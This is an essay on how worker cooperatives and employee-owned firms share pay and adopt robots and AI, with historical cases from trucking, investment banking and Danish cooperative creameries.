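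The new cooperatives also had fewer managers. They were about 22 percentage points more likely than the comparison firms to have none, mainly because managers left and nobody replaced them. A conventional owner might have saved money the same way, but would usually have wanted someone to supervise the staff.

Employment fell by about 35% relative to the comparison firms in the first years. Benveniste attributes this mainly to workers choosing not to join. Joining meant putting their unemployment benefits into a firm that had just failed, and high earners were especially likely to leave. But the data can't separate resignations from dismissals, and lenders may have pressed the new cooperatives to cut staff.

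By the third year, the difference in employment was no longer statistically significant, and Benveniste treats the loss as temporary. But he still estimates that employment in years three to five was about 15% lower than at the comparison firms, with a range from 37% lower to 16% higher. Employment clearly recovered somewhat, but 26 buyouts are too few to show that it recovered completely.

The people who did join were about 13 percentage points more likely than workers in the comparison firms to be employed anywhere two years later. The cooperatives were also 9 percentage points more likely to survive their fourth year, although most of that advantage had gone by the fifth. A better chance of having a job might be worth a 5% cut in total pay. Total pay doesn't include this benefit, which is the kind the ownership view would predict, since the members themselves decide whether to cut jobs.

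The study is less informative about good years. A firm that has just failed has little rent to divide, and the buyouts had no measurable effect on value added per worker, so Benveniste observed how worker-owners share hardship. A healthy cooperative that buys an AI system and earns an extra 100,000 would have to decide how to divide a gain. Cooperative pay is also unusually flexible. As Pérotin notes, members who raise their pay in a good year may decide to cut it later. Conventional firms find it hard to cut pay, which may make them more reluctant to raise it. A cooperative's pay could therefore rise more in a boom and fall more in a slump than a conventional firm's, even if the cooperative has not changed how it divides its income.

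### Why high earners leave

One member, one vote lets the majority decide the minority's pay. Suppose three members of a ten-person cooperative each bring in 100,000 and the other seven bring in 60,000 each, so there is 720,000 to share. If they share it equally, everyone gets 72,000 and the seven gain 12,000 each. But if the three could earn 90,000 elsewhere, they will leave, and the seven will be back at 60,000. The seven do better by paying the three 90,000 each, just enough to keep them, and dividing the other 450,000, which gives them about 64,300 each.

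Benveniste uses a model of this kind to explain why high earners' pay fell. In his version, workers also put in less effort when they have to share more of what they produce, which limits how much redistribution the majority wants. With workforce proportions from his data and assumed skill levels, blue-collar workers in the model earn about 1% more than in a conventional firm, and white-collar workers about 4% less. Managers leave because the majority is better off without them.

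Something similar seems to happen in established cooperatives. Burdín (2016), in *Equality Under Threat by the Talented*, used social security records from 1997 to 2010 to study worker-controlled firms in Uruguay. People who moved between these firms and conventional ones earned about 2.7% more in the worker-controlled firms, though the estimate is only marginally significant. Compared with similar workers in conventional firms, workers in these firms earned 18% more at the 20th percentile of the pay distribution and 4% less at the 80th. Part of the difference at the lower end reflects who chooses to work in these firms, but the pattern remained when Burdín controlled for fixed differences between individuals.

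In any given month, members of worker-controlled firms who were paid more than their firm's median wage were 3.7 times as likely to resign as members paid less. To check whether highly paid people change jobs more often everywhere, Burdín also looked at conventional firms, using tax records from 2009 to 2012, and found that high earners there were less likely to leave than their colleagues. Most people who left worker-controlled firms earned less afterwards, but those who had been in the top fifth of their firm's pay scale earned 7 to 9% more, so they had probably been giving up some income by staying.

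High earners left less often when their firm had larger differences in pay. They left more often when other employers paid well, and a better job market affected their decisions more than those of low earners. Founding members were less likely to leave than people who joined later. Burdín suggests that founders believe more strongly in the cooperative idea, although he accepts that they may just have more invested in their own firm.

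Burdín's data can't fully separate the effect of worker control from the effect of who joins. People who dislike inequality may prefer to work in a cooperative and then vote for equal pay. Burdín therefore advises against treating the link between democracy and equal pay as causal. Some evidence does suggest that the firms themselves matter. Uruguayan cooperatives that began as bankrupt conventional firms have pay differences about as narrow as those founded from scratch. Workers in a bankrupt firm mostly wanted to save their jobs, so they were less likely to have joined because of their views on equality.

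In both the Italian and Uruguayan results, worker control clearly affects how workers divide their pay among themselves but has a small or uncertain effect on how much they earn on average. Nearly the opposite happened with patents, where established workers and high earners got most of the staff's share.

The difference would affect how an AI gain is divided. Suppose the ten-person cooperative with three high earners buys a system that adds 100,000 a year, and the three still can't earn more than 90,000 elsewhere. The other seven could then vote themselves the entire gain, about 14,300 each. But if AI also makes the three more valuable to other firms, and competitors offer them 100,000, the cooperative has to match that. The three get 10,000 more each, which leaves 10,000 more for each of the seven. Everyone then receives the same increase, as much because of the competitors' offers as because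 of the members' votes.

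## Whether worker-owned firms adopt new technology

Workers can share a gain from AI only if their firm makes one. In the earlier example where every rival adopts AI and prices fall, a firm that doesn't adopt it takes in 80,000 a year less than before. A ten-member cooperative would lose 8,000 per member, and the members' votes would decide only how to share the loss. If worker-owned firms are slow to adopt AI, their workers might earn more as employees of a firm that adopts it faster.

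Economists have doubted since the 1970s that workers who own a firm will invest enough in it. However, the largest studies of robots and AI cover ESOPs and works councils, which give workers only part of the ownership and control they would have in a cooperative.

### Why worker-owners might hold back

A cooperative member usually loses her claim on the surplus when she leaves. Suppose ten members can buy a machine for 100,000 out of this year's surplus, and it will add 25,000 a year for ten years. Each gives up 10,000 now and gets back 2,500 a year for as long as she stays. A member who will retire in three years gets back only 7,500, so she should vote against the machine even though it returns two and a half times its cost. If six of the ten are in her position, the cooperative won't buy it. A shareholder planning to sell in three years would not have this problem, because the buyer would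 pay for the remaining seven years of earnings.

A loan would let members pay for the machine while they use it. But banks want security, and members may have few savings to offer. Members also can't sell many voting shares to investors without giving up control. Italian law, for example, limits outside investors to a third of the votes in a worker cooperative. Members already depend on the firm for their jobs, so they may not want to risk their savings on it too.

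Cooperative law can offset some of this. Italian cooperatives must put at least 30% of their profits into indivisible reserves, as Benveniste explains, and that money is exempt from profit tax. A member close to retirement has little reason to oppose spending these reserves on a machine, because they can't be paid out to her.

AI also weakens the short-horizon argument. The system in the earlier example costs 20,000 a year and earns 120,000 in the same year, so even a member who is about to retire gains from it. The argument still applies to upfront costs, such as reorganising work and training people.

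The evidence that worker-owners underinvest is weak. In the April 2026 version of his study of Italian buyouts, Benveniste estimates that assets per worker were 21% lower in the bought-out firms than in the comparison firms. With balance sheets for only 34 buyouts, he can't distinguish that from no difference. In *Productivity, Capital and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (2009), Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago found that French worker cooperatives were not always smaller or less well capitalised than other firms, and grew at least as fast.

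Members may also oppose new technology because they fear losing their jobs, and AI strengthens that fear. In the earlier example, a member with a one-in-five chance of losing her job to the AI system should vote against buying it. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2024), in *Are Employee-Owned Firms Luddites?*, compare this fear with that of the nineteenth-century English textile workers who opposed new machines. They add that unions historically resisted mechanisation and early computer-controlled machine tools, which threatened skilled jobs.

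### Why they might adopt sooner

Conventional firms can also underinvest, because employers invest less if they expect workers to bargain for part of the return. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) call this problem "hold-up" in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*. It mostly disappears in a cooperative whose workers are all members, because the workers who might demand a share of the return also paid for the investment.

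Worker-owners may also know more about which technology would help. Workers have a reason to hide what they know if they fear that the firm will use it to replace them, as the experiment by Cullen and colleagues suggested. They lose less by sharing it if they can protect their jobs. When Adrianto and colleagues visited two cooperatives in Mondragon, the Basque cooperative group, the chief executives said that nobody there opposed automation, because nobody would lose a job over it and everyone would benefit from the higher productivity. Chief executives are not the best source on what their workers think, but their reasoning matches the example in which members share out the saved hours.

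In *Corporate Governance, Ownership, and the Introduction of New Technology*, Adrianto and Ben-Ner write that ESOP companies consider jobs as well as profits, share more information with staff, and look further ahead than conventional companies. They conclude that ESOP companies should therefore assess new technology more carefully, which could lead them to buy more of it or less.

### Robots and AI in ESOP plants

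Adrianto and Ben-Ner compare ESOP and conventional manufacturing plants in the United States from 2010 to 2022. They infer which plants use robots or AI from 14.2 million job advertisements, because no official register records this. They count a plant as a user once at least ten of its advertisements for production jobs contain a term such as "robotics" or "machine learning". By the end of 2022 the data covered about 373,000 plants, of which 31,000 belonged to 975 ESOP companies.

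| | Robots | AI |
|---|---|---|
| ESOP plants using it at the end of 2022 | 1.96% | 2.35% |
| Conventional plants using it | 0.46% | 0.54% |
| Odds for ESOP plants relative to conventional plants, allowing for industry, area and size | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| The same, also allowing for stock-market listing and use of the other technology | 2.1 times | 1.4 times (not significant) |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so for technologies this rare, 2.1 times the odds means roughly 2.1 times the probability. Without any adjustment, ESOP plants were more than four times as likely to use either technology, but the difference shrank with each factor the researchers controlled for. If the data had included profits or management quality, the remaining gap for robots might have shrunk further.

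The true difference in AI use could be larger than 1.4 times, though, because that figure is adjusted for robot use. If employee ownership made companies keener on technology in general, it would raise their use of both robots and AI, and comparing only firms with similar robot use would hide part of its effect on AI.

The way the researchers identify robot users may also favour ESOP plants, which posted 124 jobs each on average, compared with 30 for conventional plants. The average ESOP plant therefore counts as a user if one in twelve of its advertisements mentions robots, while the average conventional plant needs one in three. The study adjusts for size using the number of advertisements in a plant's first year, but this may not remove the advantage completely. However, a plant that trains its existing staff to run a robot may never advertise for the skill. If ESOP companies do this more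 often, the data understate their use of robots.

The average ESOP company in the data has 32 plants, while the average conventional company has fewer than four. Just 62 companies own 28% of the ESOP plants. Their ESOPs came out of union bargaining, and three-quarters of these companies are listed on the stock market. Employees typically own only 2 to 3% of a listed company, so their shares probably don't explain most of its decisions about robots.

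### Larger stakes and new plans

ESOP plants whose employees owned more tended to adopt more new technology. An extra $100,000 of plan assets per participant was associated with about 38% higher odds of using AI and 10% higher odds of using robots, though the robot result was only marginally significant. *Corporate governance, ownership, and the introduction of new technology* interprets this as a sign that employee-owners welcome automation for its financial returns.

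A simpler explanation is that plan assets rise when the company's shares become more valuable, and a company with valuable shares can more easily afford AI. The fraction of the company that employees own is a better measure of their ownership. Among listed ESOP companies, that fraction had no relationship with AI use and at most a weak one with robot use.

A better test is to follow plants whose company introduces an ESOP. Adrianto and Ben-Ner compared 922 such plants with others of similar size in the same industries and areas. Over the year of the change and the next four, the share using robots rose 0.6 percentage points more than in the comparison plants, from a starting level of 1.3%. The share using AI rose 0.7 points more, from 0.5%. Both increases are statistically significant and large relative to their starting levels, but each amounts to only about six additional plants out of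 922.

This comparison controls for lasting differences between the two groups by looking at changes within the same plants. But companies choose when to introduce an ESOP. A company might do so when it is expanding or when its founder sells the business, and either event could also bring new equipment. The plan's tax advantages could also free money for machines, and that investment would be an effect of tax policy rather than of employees' interest in technology.

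### Jobs after adoption

Adrianto and Ben-Ner also found that job postings rose by about 80 more at ESOP plants that adopted robots than at conventional adopters, from an average of 90 before adoption. For AI, the difference was 87, from an average of 110. But job postings measure vacancies, not employment, so a plant with high turnover can post many without growing. In the January 2024 version of the research, Adrianto and colleagues found that hiring rose more at conventional plants after they adjusted for plant size. The two versions use different rules for identifying which plants use the technologies, but the reversal suggests that the result depends on how researchers treat size.

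The study has actual employment figures for only 36 ESOP plants that adopted robots and 40 that adopted AI, which it compares with ESOP plants that did not adopt. The robot plants ended up with about 25 fewer employees on an average of 641, a difference well within the margin of error. The AI plants gained about 237 on an average of 788. That gain is statistically significant when measured in number of employees but not in proportional growth, so a few large plants may account for it. Because the comparison includes only ESOP plants, it can't show whether ESOP companies protect jobs better than conventional ones.

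The data end in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. "AI" in this study therefore mostly means machine learning and computer vision that specialists had to build or adapt, rather than a subscription that any office worker can use.

Unlike members of a cooperative, employees in an ESOP usually can't vote down a machine that threatens their jobs. They also have less reason to oppose long-term investment, because they cash in their shares when they leave. The study gives some evidence that giving employees shares does not discourage managers from adopting robots, but little evidence about what workers would choose if the decision were theirs.

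### Productivity after a company adopts an ESOP

Adopting technology is useful only if the firm then produces more. In *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*, Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) estimate that introducing an ESOP raised labour productivity in US manufacturing by 5.6 to 6.7%. The seven researchers include Freeman, Blasi and Kruse, who have long argued for wider employee ownership.

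Their data are much better than those of earlier studies, which mostly covered listed companies or small samples. They combined confidential Census Bureau records from 2010 and 2015 with the pension filings that identify ESOPs. This gave them 6,200 plants in 1,000 ESOP companies and 37,800 plants in 21,500 others, including private companies. But the estimate depends on the roughly 600 plants that adopted an ESOP between the two years, according to NCEO's *Research on Federal Datasets Finds Employee Ownership Companies More Productive*. The increase is the total over five years, or a little over 1% a year.

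The researchers measured productivity as the value of shipments and inventory per hour worked. Well-run companies might be both more likely to adopt an ESOP and more productive, so the estimate controls for management practices. These come from a Census survey that covers how often managers track performance goals, how they respond to production problems, and whether they share information and group bonuses with ordinary workers. The estimate also controls for plant size, unions, location, materials and capital.

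Because the estimate allows for capital, it excludes any extra output that ESOP plants got by buying more machines. The 5.6 to 6.7% gain must come from something else, such as greater effort or better use of the same equipment. The study therefore supports the idea that employee ownership makes firms more productive, but it isn't evidence that employee-owned firms adopt technology sooner.

Management practices also seem to affect how much an ESOP achieves. Plants that adopted an ESOP while keeping group bonuses for ordinary workers gained about 13%, roughly twice the average, possibly because workers receive bonuses within the year but may wait decades for an ESOP account to pay out.

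The researchers describe the effect as causal, partly because it held up when they used instrumental variables. This method relies on an outside factor that influences whether a company adopts an ESOP but has no other effect on its productivity, and researchers can't fully test whether that second condition holds. The Rutgers summary of the paper, *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*, uses the more cautious wording that adoption "is associated with" the increase.

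Another, more doubtful result is that an extra $100,000 of ESOP assets per employee was associated with about 26% higher productivity. As with AI adoption, causation could easily run the other way, because productive companies have more valuable shares.

### Voice without ownership

Many European workers have a say over technology without owning any of the firm. If that say slowed adoption, worker control through ownership would probably slow it too. Belloc and colleagues used a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 workplaces across the European Union. About a quarter of the workplaces had a union, a works council or a similar body. Among workplaces similar in size, industry, country and other respects, those with such a body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use digital tools for analysing data. Across all workplaces, about 7% used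 robots and 45% used those digital tools.

The survey covers a single year, so it can't show whether worker representation led firms to adopt the technology. For a stronger test, Belloc and colleagues used an Italian law that gives workers the right to set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Firms just above and below that size should otherwise be much alike. Representation raised the adoption of advanced digital tools by 6 points and had no clear effect on robots, although the results varied with the method. Firms above the threshold also reported more training, and their employment did not change noticeably.

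Worker representation was associated with more technology mainly where representatives influenced training and the organisation of work. The link with robots was strongest where many jobs were unpleasant or physically demanding, so workers may welcome machines that take over the worst tasks. However, Belloc and colleagues cite a German study that found less use of digital technology in plants with works councils, except where much of the work was physically demanding.

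German works councils, which are elected by staff, are a useful comparison because an employer has to go to a labour court to override their veto on a dismissal. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, found that plants with councils were no less likely to adopt robots. They also followed 17,721 production workers in 718 plants, comparing workers whose plants first adopted robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers whose plants never did. Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer over the next three years in plants with a council, but had no such effect in plants without one.

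Total employment grew by similar amounts in plants with and without councils, but plants with councils kept more of their existing workers and hired fewer new ones. Wages did not rise more overall in plants with councils, but workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, mainly because the councils prevented pay cuts. When labour was scarce, councils made little difference to who stayed, since employers had their own reasons to keep people. That fits the view that scarcity protects workers whatever their formal rights.

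Councils may also affect which machines a plant buys. If a robot costs 65,000 a year and replaces a worker who earns 70,000, the firm saves only 5,000 a year, while the worker loses her whole wage until she finds another job. A firm that has to bargain over the dismissal may decide that this saving is too small to justify it, and buy only robots that save much more. Consistent with this, plants with councils had no more robots per worker than others, but a larger share of their robots were the big, fenced-off kind that usually produce more.

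Around the time of adoption, the share of workers trained at these plants was about 15 percentage points higher than at other adopters, up from a gap of 5 points beforehand. Their productivity was about 30% higher than other adopters' after adoption, but it had already been somewhat higher before. These comparisons cover only about 200 plants, and Findeisen and colleagues treat them as descriptive patterns, not as effects of the councils.

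### When members vote on the technology

Members of a cooperative can reject a decision that a works council could only delay or reshape. *Democratic Innovation in Mondragon* (Frey, Gnisa and Lopez, 2026) describes how this works in a group of 83 cooperatives that, with their subsidiaries, employ about 70,000 people. Members vote on large investments at an annual assembly and on an innovation plan every four years. At one car-parts maker with about 4,000 employees, they approved a new factory and a move into components for electric vehicles. Engineers and managers then choose the machines, and ordinary workers have no vote on those.

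The members' power over the plan still gives managers a reason to listen. The same company introduced a process for recycling aluminium that produced vapours and made the shop floor very unpleasant. The social council, which members elect to represent workers' concerns, called for the project to stop. Engineers responded by finding a way to clean the metal before melting it, so the company kept the modified process.

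Ownership didn't remove all the conflicts. The same company uses time studies to set the pace of work on new machines, much as a conventional manufacturer would. Frey and colleagues found that members mostly thought about innovation as owners concerned with competitiveness, and they link the group's preference for gradual improvements to its protection of members' jobs. But they interviewed only eight people, just one of whom had worked on the shop floor, so workers who disliked the new machines may have had less chance to say so.

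Statistical evidence on cooperatives is mixed. Mirabel and Quignon (2025), in *Employee ownership and technological innovation*, followed French worker cooperatives from 2014 to 2018. Cooperatives innovated more when a larger share of their workers were owners, but less when a larger share of their owners were workers. A cooperative in which all staff are owners, alongside some outside owners, would do well on both measures. Similarly, *Cooperatives in the Twin Transition* (2026), a survey of 61 industrial cooperatives in north-eastern Italy, finds more adoption of digital and green technology where governance includes several kinds of stakeholder.

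Neither study compares cooperatives with conventional firms, so they can't show which adopt new technology sooner. Their results fit the argument about capital, because outside owners can bring money that members lack. If that argument is right, a cooperative may have to pay for new technology by giving outsiders part of the surplus it produces, and perhaps some of the votes.

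## How earlier technologies changed who owned firms

If technology determines which forms of ownership survive, ownership in an industry should change most where a new technology is most useful. Economists have tested this in American trucking and investment banking, where larger companies replaced owner-operated businesses and partnerships. In Danish dairying, a new machine had the opposite effect, and thousands of small farmers became part-owners of factories.

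### Why some truck drivers own their trucks

Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, compared American truck drivers who own their trucks, called owner-operators, with company drivers, whose trucks belong to their employer, usually a trucking firm (a "carrier").

A truck lasts longest at a steady, moderate speed, but a driver may prefer to go fast, take a long break and still arrive on time. Whoever owns the truck, the driver or the carrier, pays for the extra wear. Until the late 1980s, a carrier had little way of knowing how a driver had treated its truck.

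Driver ownership also has a drawback. A truck that has delivered its cargo far from home needs a load for the way back, and the carrier's dispatcher usually arranges one while the truck is on the road. By custom, whoever owns the truck has the final say over its use. An owner-operator can refuse the load and drive off, while a company driver who quits must find her own way home. Dispatchers therefore have less reason to line up a profitable but tightly timed pickup for an owner-operator. She may also spend time looking for other loads to strengthen her bargaining position, and the two may waste hours haggling.

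Suppose, with invented figures, that hard driving on a 1,000-mile trip does $100 of damage to the truck and gives the driver extra rest worth $60 to her. If she owns the truck, she bears the damage herself and has no reason to drive hard, which avoids the net loss of $40. If driver ownership also leads to disputes over return loads that waste $25 per trip, it is still better by $15. On a 150-mile trip she has little time to make up, so hard driving might cause a net loss of only $10. The disputes would still waste $25, so the carrier should own the truck.

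On-board computers change who should own the truck for the long trip. The carrier can now see how she drove and penalise hard driving, so the loss of 40 disappears whoever owns the truck. The 25 is still lost in disputes if she owns it, but not if the carrier does, so the carrier should now own this truck too.

### Trucks with computers

The computers came in two kinds. A trip recorder, which cost about $500 in 1992, logged speed, acceleration and fuel use, and the carrier read the data when the truck returned. The other kind, which cost $3,000 to $4,000, also transmitted the truck's location and let the driver and dispatcher exchange short messages.

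Baker and Hubbard used Census Bureau surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. Almost no truck had a computer in 1987. By 1992, among trucks driven by company drivers, 35% of those that worked 500 miles or more from base had one, compared with 7% of those that stayed within 50 miles. Over the same period, the share of trucks owned by their drivers fell at every distance.

| Usual distance from base | Driver-owned, 1987 | Driver-owned, 1992 |
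|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

Driver ownership nearly halved on short trips, where few trucks had computers, so something else was also reducing it. To separate the effect of computers from other causes, Baker and Hubbard divided the industry into narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans by trucks based in California. They then asked whether driver ownership fell most in the segments that adopted the most computers.

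Computers reduced driver ownership of trucks, at least on long hauls. When a fifth of a segment's trucks got computers, driver ownership fell by about 8% of its starting level across all distances and by 15% on long hauls. Another method that used many more small segments gave 13% and 17%. The effect was also larger for trailers that can usually find a return load than for logging or livestock trailers, which often go home empty. This fits the theory, because an owner-operator has nothing to bargain over when there is no return load.

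Carriers may have bought computers in segments that were already moving away from owner-operators. To account for this, Baker and Hubbard also made an estimate using only the adoption explained by type of cargo. Petroleum carriers, for instance, want records to show insurers, which has little to do with who owns the truck. By this estimate, computers account for 2.3 percentage points of the 4.5-point fall in driver ownership. Across their methods, they attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall to computers.

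The size of the effect depends on the method. A simpler calculation that included every segment found no clear effect. Baker and Hubbard explain that nearly half of the segments had no owner-operators in either year, so their share could not fall. The difference between long and medium hauls was statistically significant in only some versions.

Fuel use gives a partial check on whether the computers changed how people drove. Long-haul company trucks with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without. Recorders also help mechanics maintain the engine, but that should benefit owner-operators' trucks as much, and theirs got only 0.13 more. The difference of 0.16 miles per gallon is worth about $620 a year for a truck that covers 100,000 miles, with fuel at $1 a gallon. However, on long hauls, company drivers without a computer used no more fuel than owner-operators without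 one, although under the theory owners should drive more carefully. Carriers may already have been using owner-operators for the trips where bad driving was hardest to prevent, which would hide the difference.

Baker and Hubbard conclude that trucking firms became larger and more integrated because carriers shifted work from independent drivers to their own. They infer this from truck ownership and did not measure firm size.

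The surveys also didn't record what drivers earned, so they can't show who received the saving. Long-distance drivers usually earned a rate per mile or a share of the load's revenue, whether or not they owned the truck. A company driver who saved fuel by driving steadily therefore had no automatic claim on the $620. She also lost the longer breaks and the right to refuse a load, but she no longer had to put her own money into a truck, which some drivers may have considered a good exchange. If other carriers bought the same recorders, competition would have passed much of the saving on to the firms whose goods they carried.

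### When the same device monitors and coordinates

The computers had a different effect on another ownership decision, which is whether a company that needs to move goods, such as a supermarket chain, uses its own trucks or hires a carrier. Baker and Hubbard (2003) studied that choice in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, using the same surveys plus the one from 1997.

Companies tend to use their own trucks when they want drivers to do more than drive, such as unloading and sorting packaged goods. These extra tasks make drivers harder to manage, because a driver who wastes time unloading can make it up by speeding, and arrival times alone won't show this. Trip recorders do, so they made it easier for companies to run their own fleets, and more loads moved in companies' own trucks.

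Location tracking and messaging moved trucking work from companies' own fleets to independent carriers. Few companies have enough goods going both ways to fill a truck on a round trip, so someone has to find other customers' loads for it. Independent carriers have a stronger incentive to do this because they profit from each load they find. Their dispatchers can also predict when a truck will be free to within about half an hour if the driver only drives, but only to within two or three hours if the driver also handles the goods. Knowing each truck's location made carriers even better at matching trucks with loads.

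In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of two cafés, better coordination gives one headquarters a reason to own more, but in trucking it led companies to own less and buy trucking services from specialists. AI can both monitor staff and coordinate their work, so the trucking result is a reason to doubt that AI will always produce larger firms. Baker and Hubbard leave open whether the pattern holds in other industries.

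None of these changes returned trucks to driver ownership. In the 2004 study, the tracking and messaging features had no clear separate effect on driver ownership in one set of estimates and reduced it further in the other. Hired carriers and private fleets both rely mainly on company drivers, so a driver's work could move from one to the other without giving her any claim on the profits.

### How partnerships trained their successors

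Investment banks help companies sell new shares and bonds, and advise them on takeovers. Until 1970 the New York Stock Exchange barred its member firms from becoming public companies, and most of the leading banks were partnerships. After the exchange relaxed the rule, the banks sold shares to the public in waves, ending with Goldman Sachs in 1999. In *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships*, Morrison and Wilhelm (2008) set out to explain the order in which the banks went public.

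In their explanation, judging what a client needs or what investors will pay is tacit knowledge that junior bankers learn by working beside senior ones. No contract can make a senior banker teach well, and a junior who has learned the job could take that skill to a competitor.

An earlier paper, *Partnership firms, reputation and human capital*, argues that a partnership solves both problems. Outsiders can't easily tell which of a partnership's staff are good, so other firms would pay a skilled junior less than she is worth, and she stays until she becomes a partner. She must then buy a stake that isn't traded on a stock exchange, so when she retires she can sell it only to the next generation of partners. They will pay well only if they have the skill to keep the fees coming in, which gives her a financial reason to train them.

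The arrangement works only in small firms. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a successor costs a partner 50,000 in lost time and adds 1,000,000 to the value of the firm. In a firm with ten equal partners, her share of the increase is 100,000, so she does the training. In a firm with fifty, her share is 20,000, so she would rather leave the training to the others. Partners can prevent this by watching one another, which is easy when they share a room but much harder across dozens of offices.

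A partnership therefore has to stay small, and it can raise only as much money as its few partners own. This limit mattered little while banking needed little capital. Morrison, Schenone and colleagues report in *Investment-Banking Relationships* that in 1953 Morgan Stanley and Kuhn, Loeb, two of the top ten underwriters, each had less than $6 million in capital.

### Two waves of flotation

Computers first changed the part of the securities business that handled many small trades. From the late 1950s, they could process these trades in batches overnight, which favoured firms with enough trades to keep the machines busy. Firms that did not adapt could not cope with the paperwork as trading grew, and about 160 members of the New York Stock Exchange had to merge or close in the late 1960s.

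The first banks to sell shares were those with large branch networks serving individual investors. Merrill Lynch did so in 1971, and Dean Witter and E.F. Hutton in 1972. These firms depended less on relationships with companies, so they had less to lose from weaker mentoring. Merrill already had 93 partners in 1960, when the other banks in Morrison and colleagues' sample of eight had between 20 and 45. By 1980, each of the three firms had between 4.4 and 10.5 times its 1970 capital.

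Banks that mainly served companies and large investors stayed private until the 1980s, when cheaper computing and new financial mathematics began to change their work too. Traders could price and sell complicated products using written formulas, so this part of banking relied less on experience and more on capital. Between 1981 and 1985, Morgan Stanley grew from 67 partners to 125, and its capital rose from $204 million to $672 million, or from about $3 million per partner to more than $5 million. Its 1986 flotation then doubled its capital. By 1987, Goldman Sachs and Lazard were the only major banks of this kind that had neither floated nor joined a public company.

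The timing of the banks' public offerings is the best evidence for the theory. The exchange changed its rule for every member at once, yet some banks went public within two years and others waited about fifteen, roughly in the order in which technology transformed their business. The rule change was itself partly tied to technology, since members voted to relax the rule while many of them were short of money for computers.

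Partners' careers also changed before the flotations began. In the eight banks Morrison and colleagues studied, the average partner had served 14.7 years in 1957 but only 7.6 in 1970. Some of this drop may reflect growth, because appointing many new partners lowers a firm's average even if nobody leaves. But in the early 1970s the financial press began to report bankers changing firms and clients changing banks, which supports the idea that the old arrangement was weakening.

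This evidence is weaker than the evidence from trucking because it comes from only a few banks and much else was changing at the time. Large institutions were replacing small investors, and fixed commissions on trades ended in 1975. Both changes would have pushed banks to grow even if the value of training had not changed. Goldman Sachs had access to the same technology and remained a partnership for almost three decades after the New York Stock Exchange allowed member firms to go public. From 1978 to 1989 it refused almost all work for hostile bidders, mainly because it thought its relationships with other clients were worth more.

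### Who gained from the change in banking

Existing partners probably gained most when their firms went public. They could then sell their stakes to any investor, whereas before they could sell only to younger colleagues, who had to find the money. Junior bankers lost the chance to buy in on the old partnership terms.

Skilled employees didn't necessarily lose, however. Morrison and colleagues link the new technology to higher demand for skilled staff, rising relative pay and a wider gap between the best-paid and everyone else. A star trader in a public company could earn a great deal without being an owner, because competitors wanted to hire her. This fits the competition view better than the ownership view, though the evidence doesn't show how the banks' extra income was split between staff and shareholders.

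Clients had more choice and became less loyal to their banks. In 1959 the average client of the thirty largest banks gave over 80% of its business to banks it had used in the previous ten years. By 2009 that share had fallen to about 50%. Companies could now make banks compete on price, but a bank that expects to keep a client for decades has more reason to give honest advice than one that may never see the client again.

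Chen, Morrison and colleagues (2018), in *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships*, tested whether banks' own growth drove clients away. They followed companies that issued shares or bonds between 1960 and 1998 and already had a relationship with one of 30 banks. Companies were more likely to leave as their bank gained capital or senior bankers, or when it went public. Because banks that grew may also differ in other ways, the researchers tried to isolate the effect of growth by using the dates when each bank's partners had joined the partnership. Partners who rose before computers were common should be slower to adopt them, which would keep their bank simpler. The result held, but the method assumes that older partners did not affect client loyalty in any other way.

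Small firms returned where judgement still mattered most. In *Two Modes of Investment Banking*, Morrison and Wilhelm describe the advisory "boutiques" that bankers began to set up around 1990, partly because clients distrusted large banks that gave advice while also trading for themselves. These firms suggest that technology can split an industry between large companies and small specialists. They do not prove that partnership survives, because small firms can also have outside shareholders, a possibility that law and accounting firms now face too.

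### The machine that was too big for a farm

To make butter, Danish farmers in the 1870s poured milk into shallow containers and waited for the cream to rise. Better-equipped dairies sped this up with cold water and ice. The automatic cream separator, invented in 1878, was a centrifuge that spun the cream out at once. It yielded 25 to 30% more butter from the same milk than the simplest method, and over 10% more than the best ice dairies, according to Henriksen, Lampe and Sharp's *The Role of Technology and Institutions for Growth*. Denmark had about 90 separators in 1881 and about 2,200 by 1887.

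The first steam-driven machines needed the milk of 300 to 400 cows, but the average Danish herd had between 6 and 14. Even the large estates in an 1882 survey averaged only about 75. If one owner had needed to supply all the milk for a machine, Denmark would have needed far larger farms, and many small tenants would have become farm labourers.

Farmers pooled their milk in cooperative creameries, which are butter factories owned by the farmers who supply the milk. They set up the first one in 1882, and hundreds more had spread across the country by 1890. These creameries are producers' cooperatives rather than worker cooperatives, because the milk suppliers own them.

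Cooperatives of this kind could not have worked well with the old method. Milk that had travelled a long way by cart took much longer to separate on its own, and might spoil before it did. The separator removed that obstacle and made this form of ownership possible.

Cream separators didn't require cooperative ownership. Private creameries bought milk from nearby farms and used essentially the same machines, with some success in the 1870s and 1880s, before cooperatives outcompeted them. Henriksen and colleagues give two main reasons why the cooperatives succeeded. A cooperative was a good way to pay for the expensive building, steam engine and separator, and its members received a share of the profits as well as payment for their milk.

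To see why the profit share mattered, suppose that a farmer's milk makes butter worth 100 at home and 125 at a creamery, where processing it costs 10. The gain is 15. If only one private creamery is close enough to reach before the milk spoils, it can offer her 101 and keep 14. If two compete for her milk, they may bid the price up to nearly 115. A cooperative gives her the full 115 even if there is no other creamery nearby, so joint ownership gave farmers what strong competition would have given them.

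Henriksen and colleagues compared how much butter a large sample of creameries made from their milk, to separate the effect of the cream separator from that of cooperative ownership. They estimated the most butter a given quantity of milk could yield and how far each creamery fell short of it. They concluded that the separator and cooperative ownership were both important for the industry's success.

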